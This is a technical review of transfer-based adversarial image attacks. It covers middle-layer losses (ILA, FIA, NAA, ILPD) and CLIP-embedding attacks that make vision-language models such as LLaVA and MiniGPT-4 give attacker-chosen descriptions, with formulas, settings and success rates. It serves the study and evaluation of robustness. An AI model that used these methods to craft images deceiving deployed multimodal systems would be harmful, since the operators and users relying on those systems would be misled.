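### Choosing the layer from the surrogate alone

The choice of layer can decide whether ILA helps at all. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier workshop version, reports accuracy for every layer targeted in ResNet18, using the flexible loss. ResNet18 begins with a convolution and a normalisation layer, continues with four stages of convolutions, and ends with a linear layer that produces the class scores.

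| Layer targeted in ResNet18 | ResNet18 accuracy | GoogLeNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3% | 44.5% |
| Normalisation | 12.6% | 46.0% |
| Stage 1 | 15.4% | 51.1% |
| Stage 2 | 12.7% | 43.8% |
| Stage 3 | 7.4% | 36.1% |
| Stage 4 | 5.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear layer | 6.0% | 58.0% |
| Iterative FGSM without ILA | 3.3% | 58.6% |

Stage 3 transfers best by a wide margin. Moving the loss to stage 4 removes nearly all of the benefit on GoogLeNet, even though it strengthens the attack on the surrogate, ResNet18. An attacker who chose the layer by its success on the surrogate would therefore pick stage 4, which is almost the worst choice for transfer.

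Huang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the layer without a victim model. The attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer and then measures the ratio ‖Δ″‖ / ‖Δ′‖, which they call the disturbance, at every layer of the surrogate. A value of 2 means that ILA has changed the activations at that layer twice as much as the first attack did. Each run gives one curve across the layers, which usually peaks at the targeted layer, but the peak disappears for runs that target the last layers. The attacker chooses the latest layer that still produces a peak, which is stage 3 in ResNet18.

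The workshop paper gives an intuition for the rule. A peak shows that the attack can change a layer a lot. Choosing the latest such layer leaves fewer layers to dampen the change before it reaches the output.

With iterative FGSM as the first attack, the rule gave the best layer for three of the four surrogates, measured by the victims' accuracy. For GoogLeNet, it gave layer 9 when layer 3 was best, but the victims' accuracy was at most 1.3 points higher than with layer 3. Huang and colleagues derived the rule from the same four networks, so this is not an independent test. Picking a layer from the curves may also involve some judgement. The workshop version used layer 7 for DenseNet-121 and the later version used layer 6, though the two versions used different losses.

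The best layer to target isn't always late in the network. In the ImageNet tests with Inception-v3, Huang and colleagues targeted a convolution before the first of the Inception blocks, the repeated units that make up most of the network's depth.

### Why late-middle layers might transfer best

The workshop paper starts from the idea that networks learn similar, simple features in their early layers and less similar features in later layers, where the features are more abstract. If so, the best layer to attack would be the last one whose features other networks still share.

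An experiment on single channels gives this some support. A channel is one of the grids of activations that make up a convolutional layer's output. Huang and colleagues attacked each of the 256 channels in stage 3 of ResNet18 separately and tested the images on GoogLeNet. Attacks on channels whose activations vary more across the dataset transferred better. The researchers take high variation as a sign that a channel carries a lot of information, and argue that such information is more likely to exist in other networks too. The experiment doesn't compare the two networks' channels directly, but it indicates that some features in a layer are more useful than others. Later attacks use this by weighting features by importance.

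The 2019 paper offers a more geometric explanation. ILA pushes features in a straight line along the reference change, and three things determine how well that works at a given layer.

One factor is how close the reference is to the ideal direction. Huang and colleagues define the ideal as the change that would fool the largest number of different networks, and estimate it with a perturbation designed to fool all four of their networks at once. The angle between this perturbation and the one from iterative FGSM shrinks with depth, which favours late layers.

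A straight push also works best if the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, is nearly flat. The boundary gets flatter with depth because fewer nonlinear operations remain between a late layer and the output. This again favours late layers.

In the feature space of its last layer, the surrogate's boundary is exactly linear, but the boundary that a majority vote of many networks would draw probably isn't. Pushing the features in a straight line then works on the surrogate but misses what the networks have in common. Transfer should therefore improve with depth until this effect outweighs the other two. The surrogate itself doesn't show the same decline because only its own boundary matters when it is the network under attack.

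Huang and colleagues tested the claim about direction by giving ILA the four-network perturbation as its reference. Transfer improved a lot at early layers and very little at late ones, as expected from the angles. The size of the improvement is less informative, because the four networks included the victims, so the reference contained information that a transfer attacker wouldn't have.

To test the claim about excessive flatness, they added three linear layers to ResNet18 just before its final layer. One version had a nonlinear activation function after each added layer, and the other didn't. Consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single one, so the version without activation functions is linear over a longer stretch. If flatness causes the decline, transfer should fall more steeply in that version, and it did. In the version with activation functions, ILA also did worse at earlier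 layers, which fits the claim that some flatness is helpful.

The comparison controls for distance from the output, because both versions have the same number of layers. But it tests only one architecture, and the added activation functions may also have changed which features the late layers learned. The workshop paper's explanation, that late features are peculiar to each network, could therefore account for some of the result. The experiment also didn't measure the majority-vote boundary, on which the argument depends. The three factors make a peak before the last layer plausible, but we can't predict the layer from them, so the attacker still has to read it from the disturbance curves.

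### Learning the direction from many attack steps

ILA takes its direction from the last image of the first attack and discards the rest of the run. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use every step. For step t, they record the change at the chosen layer, Δ_t, and the surrogate's loss, L_t. They then look for a vector w that predicts the loss from the change, by minimising

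Σ (w · Δ_t − L_t)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps w small. The attack then maximises w · Δ″, the loss this linear model predicts for the new image.

When λ is very large, w points in the direction of Σ L_t · Δ_t, a sum of all the changes in which those with a higher loss count for more. Suppose three steps produced the changes (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 0), with losses of 1, 2 and 3. The sum is

1 · (1, 1) + 2 · (2, 1) + 3 · (2, 0) = (11, 3)

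ILA would use only (2, 0) and ignore the second activation, while the new direction gives it some weight. If the run produces only one change, the method is identical to ILA.

The regression made little difference. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the tiny-photograph collection, the average success rate was 79.55% with the best finite λ and 79.38% with the plain weighted sum. Li and colleagues used the weighted sum in their main tests, after scaling each change to the same length so that the large late changes wouldn't dominate. The weighted sum takes practically the same computing time as ILA.

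The table gives average untargeted success on ten ImageNet victims, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of about 8.

| First attack | Alone | With ILA | With the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 25.3% | 56.5% | 60.4% |
| PGD with a random start | 29.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 34.9% | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 42.9% | 62.9% | 64.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from ILA, which adds 20 to 31 points. The weighted sum adds another 1 to 4, but its advantage nearly disappears at larger budgets. With a budget of about 25 and iterative FGSM as the first attack, ILA averages 94.9% and the weighted sum 95.1%. Momentum improves the first attack on its own but makes it a worse source of direction. TAP is the best starting point here, although it had no advantage over iterative FGSM on CIFAR-10. None of the first attacks used input diversity, so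 the table doesn't show how much a middle-layer loss adds to the strongest output-loss baseline.

Combining directions from different attacks also helped. When Li and colleagues took ten steps from iterative FGSM and ten from PGD, the average rose to 62.8%, about 2 points above the better of the two.

They also found that ILA transferred best when the first attack was short. A reference from about step 10 of iterative FGSM worked best, and one from step 100 was consistently worse, even though the step-100 images transferred better without ILA. Li and colleagues conclude that early steps overfit less to the surrogate. The best point probably wasn't earlier because each step moved a pixel by one level out of 255, so the attack needed about eight steps to use its whole perturbation budget.

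The weighted sum produced larger changes at the middle layer than ILA did, but a slightly lower cross-entropy on the surrogate. It succeeded slightly less often on the surrogate but more often on nearly every victim.

Li and colleagues chose their layers with the disturbance rule, on surrogates that had not been used to devise it. When they varied the layer, ILA and the weighted sum both transferred best at the same one, so a single choice works for both methods. A poor choice also hurt transfer less than in the ResNet18 experiment. On VGG-19, even the worst of 13 layers gave better transfer than iterative FGSM alone.

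## Weighting features by importance, 2021–2023

A loss that only measures distance at a middle layer weights all activations equally, including those that respond to patterns only the surrogate uses. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue that a classifier learns any signal that improves its accuracy, including imperceptible noise. An attack that distorts all features therefore uses part of its allowed pixel change on features the victim model may not have.

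A distance loss also ignores whether a feature raises or lowers the correct class's score. The attacker wants to weaken features that raise it and strengthen those that lower it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) that a distance loss damages both kinds.

The Feature Disruptive Attack of 2019 (not the FDA that trains small classifiers on middle layers) tried to fix this by lowering activations above the average across channels and raising those below it. But an activation's size is a poor measure of its importance, and the attack had no consistent advantage over a plain distance loss in tests by Wang, Guo and colleagues.

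### The Feature Importance-aware Attack

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) uses gradients to measure importance. Let F be the surrogate's score for the correct class, before the softmax, and let f_k(x) be the activations at layer k. On a single image, the gradient of F with respect to f_k(x) is noisy, with large values in areas away from the object. FIA therefore averages it over N randomly masked copies of the image:

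Δ = (1/C) Σ ∂F(x ⊙ Mₙ) / ∂f_k(x ⊙ Mₙ)

Each mask Mₙ sets each pixel to zero with probability p, and the constant C scales Δ to length 1. Masking preserves the object's outline and general texture but changes the fine detail. Gradients that depend on the object should stay similar from copy to copy, while the rest fluctuate and largely cancel.

The attack then uses Δ as a fixed set of weights and minimises

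Σ Δ ⊙ f_k(x′)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Minimising this sum lowers activations with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. The attacker computes Δ once, from the original picture, and then runs ordinary momentum steps.

The table uses made-up gradients for a layer with three channels, each simplified to one activation. In a real layer, each channel has a separate importance weight at every position in its grid.

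| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the original | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Masked copy 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Masked copy 2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Masked copy 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Masked copy 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Average of the copies | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| Weight after scaling | 0.78 | 0.08 | −0.62 |

Channel B has the largest gradient on the original, but the gradient's sign flips between copies, so the channel's weight is close to zero. Suppose the pixel budget allows any one of three changes to the activations. The last two columns give the resulting change in the weighted sum, which the attacker wants to make as negative as possible.

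| Change to A, B and C | Distance | Weights from the original | FIA weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, +1) | 1.4 | −0.81 | −1.40 |
| (0, −3, 0) | 3.0 | −2.44 | −0.23 |
| (+2, 0, −2) | 2.8 | +1.63 | +2.80 |

Under a distance loss, the best change is (0, −3, 0) and the second best is (+2, 0, −2), which would raise the correct class's score. Weights from the unmasked original image also rank (0, −3, 0) first. Under FIA, the best change is (−1, 0, +1), the smallest of the three.

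FIA is related to an output loss. With weights from the original image, the weighted sum is a linear estimate of the correct class's score. Minimising it resembles attacking the output with the gradient through the upper layers fixed at its starting value. The masked copies smooth this fixed gradient.

Wang, Guo and colleagues compared a loss that measured plain distance with one that used the unmasked gradient and one that used the averaged gradient. The averaged version performed best by a large margin in every case, so gradient weights alone don't explain FIA's results.

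### How much FIA improved transfer

The main experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16, ten steps and 30 masked copies. There were four surrogates and twelve victims. Five of the victims had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data. The table gives untargeted success rates for some surrogate-victim pairs. Both cross-entropy attacks use momentum.

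| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with input diversity | Distance loss | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 | 29.7% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 64.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 to VGG-16 | 46.9% | 51.5% | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 | 57.2% | 80.3% | 64.5% | 85.3% |
| VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | 80.3% | 87.2% | 73.6% | 95.7% |

FIA beats the output-loss baseline with input diversity in all four rows, by 5 to 29 points. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that it improves on earlier attacks by an average of 9.5% on the normally trained victim models and 12.8% on the adversarially trained ones.

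Transforming the input usually helped FIA too, although the effect depended on the surrogate. With Inception-v3, a combination of transformations raised FIA's success rate on the five adversarially trained victims from 24–55% to 51–65%. With VGG-16, the same combination lowered it on all five.

Some of FIA's settings would be hard to choose in a real transfer attack. Wang, Guo and colleagues shortlisted middle layers and used test results to choose the final one. They also used a masking probability of 0.3 against ordinary victim models and 0.1 against adversarially trained ones, which assumes that the attacker knows which kind to expect.

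### Neuron attribution

Zhang and colleagues object that a gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters, a problem called saturation. Suppose a neuron's contribution to the class score is the smaller of its activation and 1, and its activation is 2. The gradient is zero because slightly raising or lowering the activation doesn't change the score, but removing the neuron would lower the score by 1.

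The Neuron Attribution-Based Attack (NAA) measures gradients along a path from a black image to the original. In the example, the activation rises from 0 to 2 along this path. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the total rise of 2 gives 1, the neuron's full contribution. If F is near zero for the black image, the exact attributions of all the neurons in a layer add up to the class score.

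FIA takes its gradients from masked copies of the image, so it doesn't rely entirely on the saturated point. But masking 30% of the pixels may not be enough to leave the saturated region. If masking reduced the activation from 2 to 1.4, for example, the gradient would still be zero.

An exact calculation would need a separate gradient for every neuron in the layer, or nearly a million at each point on the path. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that two quantities do not vary together along the path: the effect of a neuron on the output, and the effect of the pixels on that neuron. The attribution of neuron j then simplifies to

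A_j ≈ (a_j − b_j) · (1/n) Σ ∂F/∂a_j

Here a_j is the neuron's activation on the image, b_j is its activation on the black image, and the sum runs over n points on the path. Each point now needs only one gradient calculation for the whole layer. Zhang and colleagues used 30 points.

The attack minimises the sum of the attributions. Treating all attributions equally worked better than weighting positive and negative ones differently or emphasising the large or small ones. In the equal-weight version, b_j and the averaged gradient stay fixed during the attack, so the loss has the same form as FIA's, a weighted sum of activations. The two attacks differ only in how they calculate the weights.

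Zhang and colleagues used the same budget and number of steps as Wang, Guo and colleagues. Their four surrogates were Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a version of ResNet-152, and each also served as a victim for the other three. They tested the losses with and without two additions, input diversity and a patch-wise step that passes any excess over a pixel's budget to neighbouring pixels.

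| Loss | Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 | With both additions | ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 | With both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32.7% | 53.6% | 54.1% | 81.8% |
| Distance | 50.8% | 59.5% | 73.6% | 60.6% |
| FIA | 71.6% | 80.1% | 83.0% | 90.0% |
| NAA | 77.1% | 83.6% | 85.9% | 92.0% |

This comparison gives every loss the same additions, so it is fairer than comparing FIA with a cross-entropy attack when only the latter has input diversity. The weighted losses still perform better, but by less. FIA's lead over cross-entropy falls from 39 to 27 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and from 29 to 8 points with ResNet-152.

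Without the additions, NAA improves on FIA by 1 to 6 points on ordinary victim models and by about 10.5 points on average on five adversarially trained ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested images made on Inception-v3 with both additions against seven other defences. The average success rate was 57.9% for NAA, 52.0% for FIA and 40.1% for cross-entropy.

### Drift from the guide

FIA and NAA change the weights on the features. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead criticise how ILA and its successors push features along a direction found by an earlier attack. These methods maximise the projection of the feature change onto that direction but don't penalise sideways movement, so the change can drift away from it.

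To measure the effect of drift, Li and colleagues used two VGG-19 networks with identical lower layers, one as the surrogate and one as the victim. The change ILA produced had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with its guide. Changes that pointed exactly along the guide fooled the victim more, even when they were somewhat smaller. Among changes with about the same projection onto the guide, those that deviated more from it produced a lower loss on the victim. Transfer is easy between networks that share lower layers, so the experiment is better evidence about direction than about how well ILA works on an unfamiliar network.

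Stretching the guide without changing its direction would avoid drift, but there may be no image within the pixel budget that produces the longer change. Li and colleagues therefore search for the direction and the length together. Split the surrogate into lower layers h and upper layers g. Intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) maximises

L( g( h(x) + (h(x′) − h(x)) / γ ), y )

where L is cross-entropy and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 10, a feature change of (3, 2) reaches the upper layers as (0.3, 0.2). The attacker looks for an image whose feature change raises the loss even at a tenth of its real size. The finished image then produces a change that is ten times as long and points in exactly the same direction. The scaling takes place only inside the surrogate.

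Making the middle-layer change ten times larger does not necessarily make the loss ten times larger, because the upper layers are nonlinear. In a direct comparison with ILA, ILPD raised the victim's loss from 4.08 to 4.54 with a smaller middle-layer change.

ILPD still computes its loss on the output, which complicates the comparison between output and middle-layer attacks. With γ = 1, ILPD is an ordinary cross-entropy attack. As γ grows, the upper layers receive features closer to those of the original image, so their gradient approaches the frozen gradient that resembles FIA's weights before averaging. The best value on ImageNet was γ = 10, the largest Li and colleagues tried, and on CIFAR-10 it was about 3.3.

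ILPD may also transfer because it keeps the surrogate's gradients closer to the victim's. During an ordinary attack, the surrogate usually becomes more wrong about the image than the victim does, so their gradients diverge. Reducing the feature change makes the surrogate less wrong, and Li and colleagues found that the gradients then stayed closer, especially after the first 20 steps. Transfer also improved when they replaced the surrogate's output gradient, or its pattern of active neurons, with the victim's. ILPD both removes drift and improves gradient alignment, so we can't tell from its success how much each contributes.

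### Results of perturbation decay

Li and colleagues compared the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 100 steps and a budget of 8. Four of the 13 victims were vision transformers. In the table, ILA++ extends the method that learns ILA's direction from many attack steps. The last two columns are averages calculated from their results for each victim.

| Attack | All 13 victims | Four transformers | Nine other victims |
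|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 22.4% | 4.3% | 30.4% |
| Cross-entropy with input diversity | 46.9% | 13.2% | 61.8% |
| NAA | 46.4% | 10.3% | 62.4% |
| ILA++ | 47.0% | 14.3% | 61.5% |
| ILPD | 57.1% | 23.5% | 72.0% |

NAA and ILA++ have nearly the same average as cross-entropy with input diversity, and NAA does worse than that baseline on every transformer. Only ILPD has a clear lead. Li and colleagues added random noise to the image during the ILPD attack because the other two middle-layer attacks also use random transformations. Some of ILPD's lead over the plain output-loss attacks may therefore come from the noise.

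Adding input diversity to ILPD gave the highest average, 63.2%. Decaying the feature change therefore still helps when the attack also uses input diversity, the standard remedy for overfitting.

### Rankings under one set of rules

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* to correct problems in how researchers evaluate transfer. The revised version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), sorts attacks into five categories and tests 23 of them against 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision.

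The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues shows how a common setup affects the ranking of the feature-level losses. All attacks in the table use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, with ten steps by default.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| The same with input diversity | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| ILA | 68.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% |
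| FIA | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% |
| NAA | 61.6% | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| ILPD | 87.4% | 72.2% | 44.6% |
| RPA | 85.8% | 76.3% | 35.9% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |

NAA no longer outperforms FIA on VGG-16 or Inception-v3, and neither attack matches cross-entropy with input diversity on Inception-v3 or ViT. ILPD still outperforms all three.

The figure for NAA may understate the attack's strength. In the benchmark, only 84.7% of NAA's images fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported at least 93% on each of their surrogates. Li and colleagues also used ResNet-50 and measured 83.0% for NAA on VGG-19, with half the benchmark's pixel budget but ten times as many steps. A short run or unsuitable settings could explain much of the difference. Giving every attack the same number of steps may not be a fair test if some need more to converge.

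RPA and BFA show that a weighted loss can do much better with different weights. RPA keeps FIA's approach but masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels. It nearly doubles FIA's success on Inception-v3 and nearly triples it on ViT. BFA calculates its weights from images produced during an iterative attack, to separate features peculiar to the surrogate from those other networks share. It had the highest average success of the benchmark's feature-based losses.

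Transforming the inputs to the surrogate can do more to fool a transformer than changing the loss. OPS, which Wang, Ge and colleagues class with input transformations rather than new losses, fooled ViT with 90.6% of its images. Comparing BFA only with cross-entropy and basic input diversity would wrongly suggest that changing the loss is the best approach.

### The best layer and vision transformers

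Wang, Guo and colleagues found that attacks on middle layers transferred best, as with ILA, and Zhang and colleagues found the same. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that early layers do worse because they have not yet formed features of whole objects.

A "middle" layer can come before the halfway point of a network. In Inception-v3, both teams attacked the first Inception block. In ResNet-152, they chose the end of the second stage, after 11 of the network's 50 residual units (the repeated groups of layers it is built from).

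ILPD is less sensitive to the choice of layer. Li and colleagues moved the split between lower and upper layers through ResNet-50 and found that any of the first eleven positions gave an average success rate above 53%. The first position gave 53.1%, more than any rival attack achieved at its chosen layer. This fits their gradient-based explanation, because the upper layers can benefit from a smaller feature change even when the split comes before the network has formed features of whole objects.

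Transformers are harder to fool than convolutional networks for every attack in the benchmark table. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) also found that relying on convolutional networks to evaluate attacks can be misleading. It re-tested 12 attacks on 18 models from four types of neural network, and found that the ranking of the attacks changed and that no single adversarial image fooled all the models.

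Li and colleagues and the 2026 benchmark both used ResNet-50 to make their images, so their results cover transformers only as victims. They don't show whether the best layer changes when the surrogate is a transformer. The ResNet layer choice has no direct equivalent in a standard vision transformer, because the transformer keeps the same grid of patch tokens throughout, while a ResNet shrinks its grid from one stage to the next.

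## Image targets and text targets in CLIP's embedding space, 2023–2025

An attacker who uses CLIP as the surrogate can specify the target with text or with an image. For example, to make a victim model describe a photograph of a cat as a picture of a car, the attacker can move the photograph's embedding towards that of a caption about a car or that of a picture of a car. These two targets are far apart because CLIP aligns text and images imperfectly. In most direct comparisons, attacks that use the image target transfer better to vision-language models.

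### A caption or a picture of it

Zhao and colleagues tested both targets in 2023. Let f be the image encoder, g the text encoder and c the target caption. With the image-to-text target, the attack searches within the pixel budget for the image x′ that maximises

f(x′) · g(c)

With the image-to-image target, a text-to-image generator h first turns the caption into a picture, and the attack maximises

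f(x′) · f(h(c))

Every embedding has length 1, so both products are cosine similarities. Because the attack doesn't backpropagate through the generator, a closed service such as Midjourney would also work.

Zhao and colleagues had reason to doubt the text target, because earlier research suggested that vision-language models can treat a caption as a bag of words, capturing little of how the words relate to each other. The similarity between an image and a caption may then be a poor guide to whether the image shows what the caption describes.

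The attacks started from ImageNet photographs. Each received a random caption from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and Stable Diffusion generated the target picture from that caption. The budget was 8, and the attack ran for 100 steps that each moved a pixel by one level. The table shows the average similarity between the image and the target caption, measured on the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Unaltered photograph | Generated target picture | Image target | Text target |
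|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |

The text target scores much higher here, but the test is biased towards it because its attack maximises the same caption similarity that the test measures. Attacks with the image target get a score close to that of the target picture.

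The order reverses on the victim models. The next table gives the CLIP score between each model's answer and the target caption. Img2Prompt converts an image into a text prompt for a language model, and MiniGPT-4 is an open chatbot that accepts images.

| Victim | Unaltered photograph | Text target | Image target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
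| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

The image target scores higher than the text target on all six victim models, but the margin varies widely. On UniDiffuser, the text target achieves about 85% of the image target's gain over the unaltered photographs. On LLaVA and Img2Prompt, both targets have little effect, so their ranking there means little.

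The text-target results for BLIP and BLIP-2 may contain a copying error. The two models have the same score on each of the five text encoders, although their scores for unaltered photographs differ. If one row is a copy, the size of the image target's lead on that model is unknown. The clear results on UniDiffuser and MiniGPT-4 don't depend on those rows.

LLaVA's low scores rose when Zhao and colleagues refined the images made with the image target by querying the victim many times and estimating a gradient from its answers. With the budget still at 8, the score increased from 0.400 to 0.542 on LLaVA and from 0.476 to 0.791 on Img2Prompt. More effective adversarial images therefore exist within the budget for both models, but matching an embedding on the surrogate didn't find them. For LLaVA, this is possibly because its language model receives patch features, not the global embedding.

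### Why a text target may overfit

Zhao and colleagues suggest that directly optimising the similarity between image and text overfits the surrogate, and their surrogate scores fit this explanation. On CLIP ViT-B/32, a picture generated from the caption has a similarity of only 0.313 to it, while a photograph of something else, attacked with the caption as its target, reaches 0.570. Ordinary pictures don't score this high, so another model has had little chance to learn the same response.

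A matching picture scores so low partly because CLIP keeps images and text in separate regions of its embedding space, a separation called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured it on 5,000 pairs of photographs and captions from COCO, and found a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Two embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart.

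Within each region, embeddings are fairly similar whatever their content. Liang and colleagues found that the embeddings of two photographs from CLIP's vision transformer have an average cosine similarity of 0.47. Two unrelated photographs can therefore be more similar to each other than a photograph is to its own caption.

CLIP's training only requires a matching pair to have a higher similarity than the wrong pairs, even if that similarity is low. The softmax in CLIP's loss divides each similarity by a temperature, which was 0.01 at the end of training. A matching picture at 0.313 and an unrelated one at 0.142 differ by 0.171, which becomes 17.1 after the division. The softmax then makes the matching picture about 27 million (e¹⁷·¹) times as probable as the unrelated one. Adding the same amount to every similarity would not change these probabilities.

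A simplified example shows how the gap could misdirect an attack. Suppose each embedding has three numbers. The first is 0.6 for pictures and −0.6 for captions, the second measures cat content, and the third measures car content. The caption "car" then has the embedding (−0.6, 0, 0.8).

| Embedding of the image | Similarity to the caption "car" | Similarity to a picture of a car |
|---|---|---|
| Original cat picture (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.36 | 0.36 |
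| Real car picture (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Cat content, moved across the gap (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Car content, moved across the gap (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The third embedding still has all its cat content and no car content, yet it is closer to the caption "car" than a real picture of a car is. An attack with a text target can therefore raise its score by moving the image's embedding toward text embeddings in general. An attack with an image target gains nothing from doing this, because its target is on the same side of the gap as the photograph.

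This link between the gap and transfer is an inference, because Liang and colleagues didn't study adversarial images, and Zhao and colleagues didn't report where their adversarial embeddings lay relative to ordinary ones. A direct test would measure whether images made with a text target move towards the average text embedding, and whether the images that move furthest towards it transfer worst.

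Matching pictures score low partly because of the gap and partly because a caption usually describes only part of a picture. *Mining Fine-Grained Image-Text Alignment for Zero-Shot Captioning via Text-Only Training* (2024) makes this second point and reports that some regions of an image are closer to the caption than the whole image is. A score of 0.570 could therefore partly reflect an embedding that contains the caption's content without the background and other details of a real picture. Such an embedding would harm transfer less than one that crosses the gap.

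Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to the encoders' random starting weights, which place images and text in separate narrow cones before training, and to training that preserves the separation. When they moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other, CLIP's loss rose. According to *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), the gap is a by-product of the contrastive loss in a high-dimensional space, and further training can close it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews these explanations along with evidence that neither the starting weights nor differences in the data cause the gap. The argument about overfitting depends only on the gap existing in the surrogate, and these works agree that it exists. If the argument is right, a text target should transfer better from a surrogate whose gap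 has been closed.

### Mixing the two targets

The attacker doesn't have to choose one target. Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, match a weighted average of the picture's embedding and the caption's:

target = α · f(picture) + (1 − α) · g(caption)

The attack builds a similar average from the embeddings of the original photograph and its caption. At each step, an open captioning model describes the current adversarial image, and the attack averages the embeddings of the image and this new caption in the same proportions. It then raises this average's similarity to the target and lowers its similarity to the original.

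The new caption is discrete text, so no gradient can pass through it to the pixels. The loss changes the pixels only through the image embedding, which it moves towards the mixed target. In the three-number example, an equal mix of the car picture and the car caption is (0, 0, 0.8), because the picture and caption components cancel. Moving the cat picture across the gap would not increase its similarity to this target, while a real car picture would have a similarity of 0.8. This may be one reason mixing helps, although Xie and colleagues instead argue that a mixed target carries richer meaning.

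The table compares the full method with the two single targets. All three attacks use a budget of 8. ViECap and SmallCap are captioning models, and both LLaVA models are version 1.5.

| Victim | Text target, CLIP score | Image target, CLIP score | Chain of Attack, CLIP score | Text target, success | Image target, success | Chain of Attack, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 0.770 | 0.754 | 0.823 | 69.3% | 76.6% | 98.4% |
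| SmallCap | 0.558 | 0.658 | 0.672 | 22.1% | 47.1% | 56.8% |
| UniDiffuser | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.752 | 80.2% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.447 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.446 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 12.3% |

The results on SmallCap support the finding that image targets transfer better. The UniDiffuser results add little evidence, because the scores for both single targets match those of Zhao and colleagues for every text encoder and probably come from the same adversarial images or answers. On ViECap, the text target is better by CLIP score but worse by success rate.

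The success rates for LLaVA overstate how often the attacks produce the target answer. A language model gives each answer 1 point if it matches the target, 0.5 if it matches neither the target nor the original, and 0 if it still matches the original, and the success rate is the average score. Under Chain of Attack, 28.4% of LLaVA-7B's answers no longer matched the original. Half a point for each of these would give 14.2%, so the reported rate of 14.5% implies that only about 0.6% of all answers matched the target. The mixed target made LLaVA wrong more often but rarely made it give the target answer.

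Mixing accounts for only part of the improvement on the other victim models too. Xie and colleagues added their changes one at a time on UniDiffuser.

| Attack | CLIP score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image target alone | 0.700 | 90.0% |
| With mixed embeddings | 0.713 | 90.6% |
| With a new caption at each step | 0.738 | 91.7% |
| With a push away from the original | 0.752 | 94.2% |

The mixed embeddings add 0.013 to the score, a quarter of the total gain. An attack with only an image target could also push away from the original, so comparing the full method with the plain image target overstates the value of text.

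The best mix of image and text targets depends on the victim model. The next table gives CLIP scores for different weights on the target image, with the remaining weight on the caption.

| Weight on the picture (α) | ViECap | SmallCap | UniDiffuser | LLaVA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.667 | 0.725 | 0.454 |
| 0.7 | 0.790 | 0.672 | 0.740 | 0.457 |
| 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.668 | 0.749 | 0.487 |
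| 0.3 | 0.821 | 0.638 | 0.752 | 0.462 |
| 0.1 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.712 | 0.454 |

ViECap scores highest when nearly all the weight is on the caption, while SmallCap's score falls sharply when the caption has less than half the weight. LLaVA-7B scores highest with an equal mix on all five text encoders used in the evaluation, although one encoder accounts for nearly half of the lead over the next-best weight.

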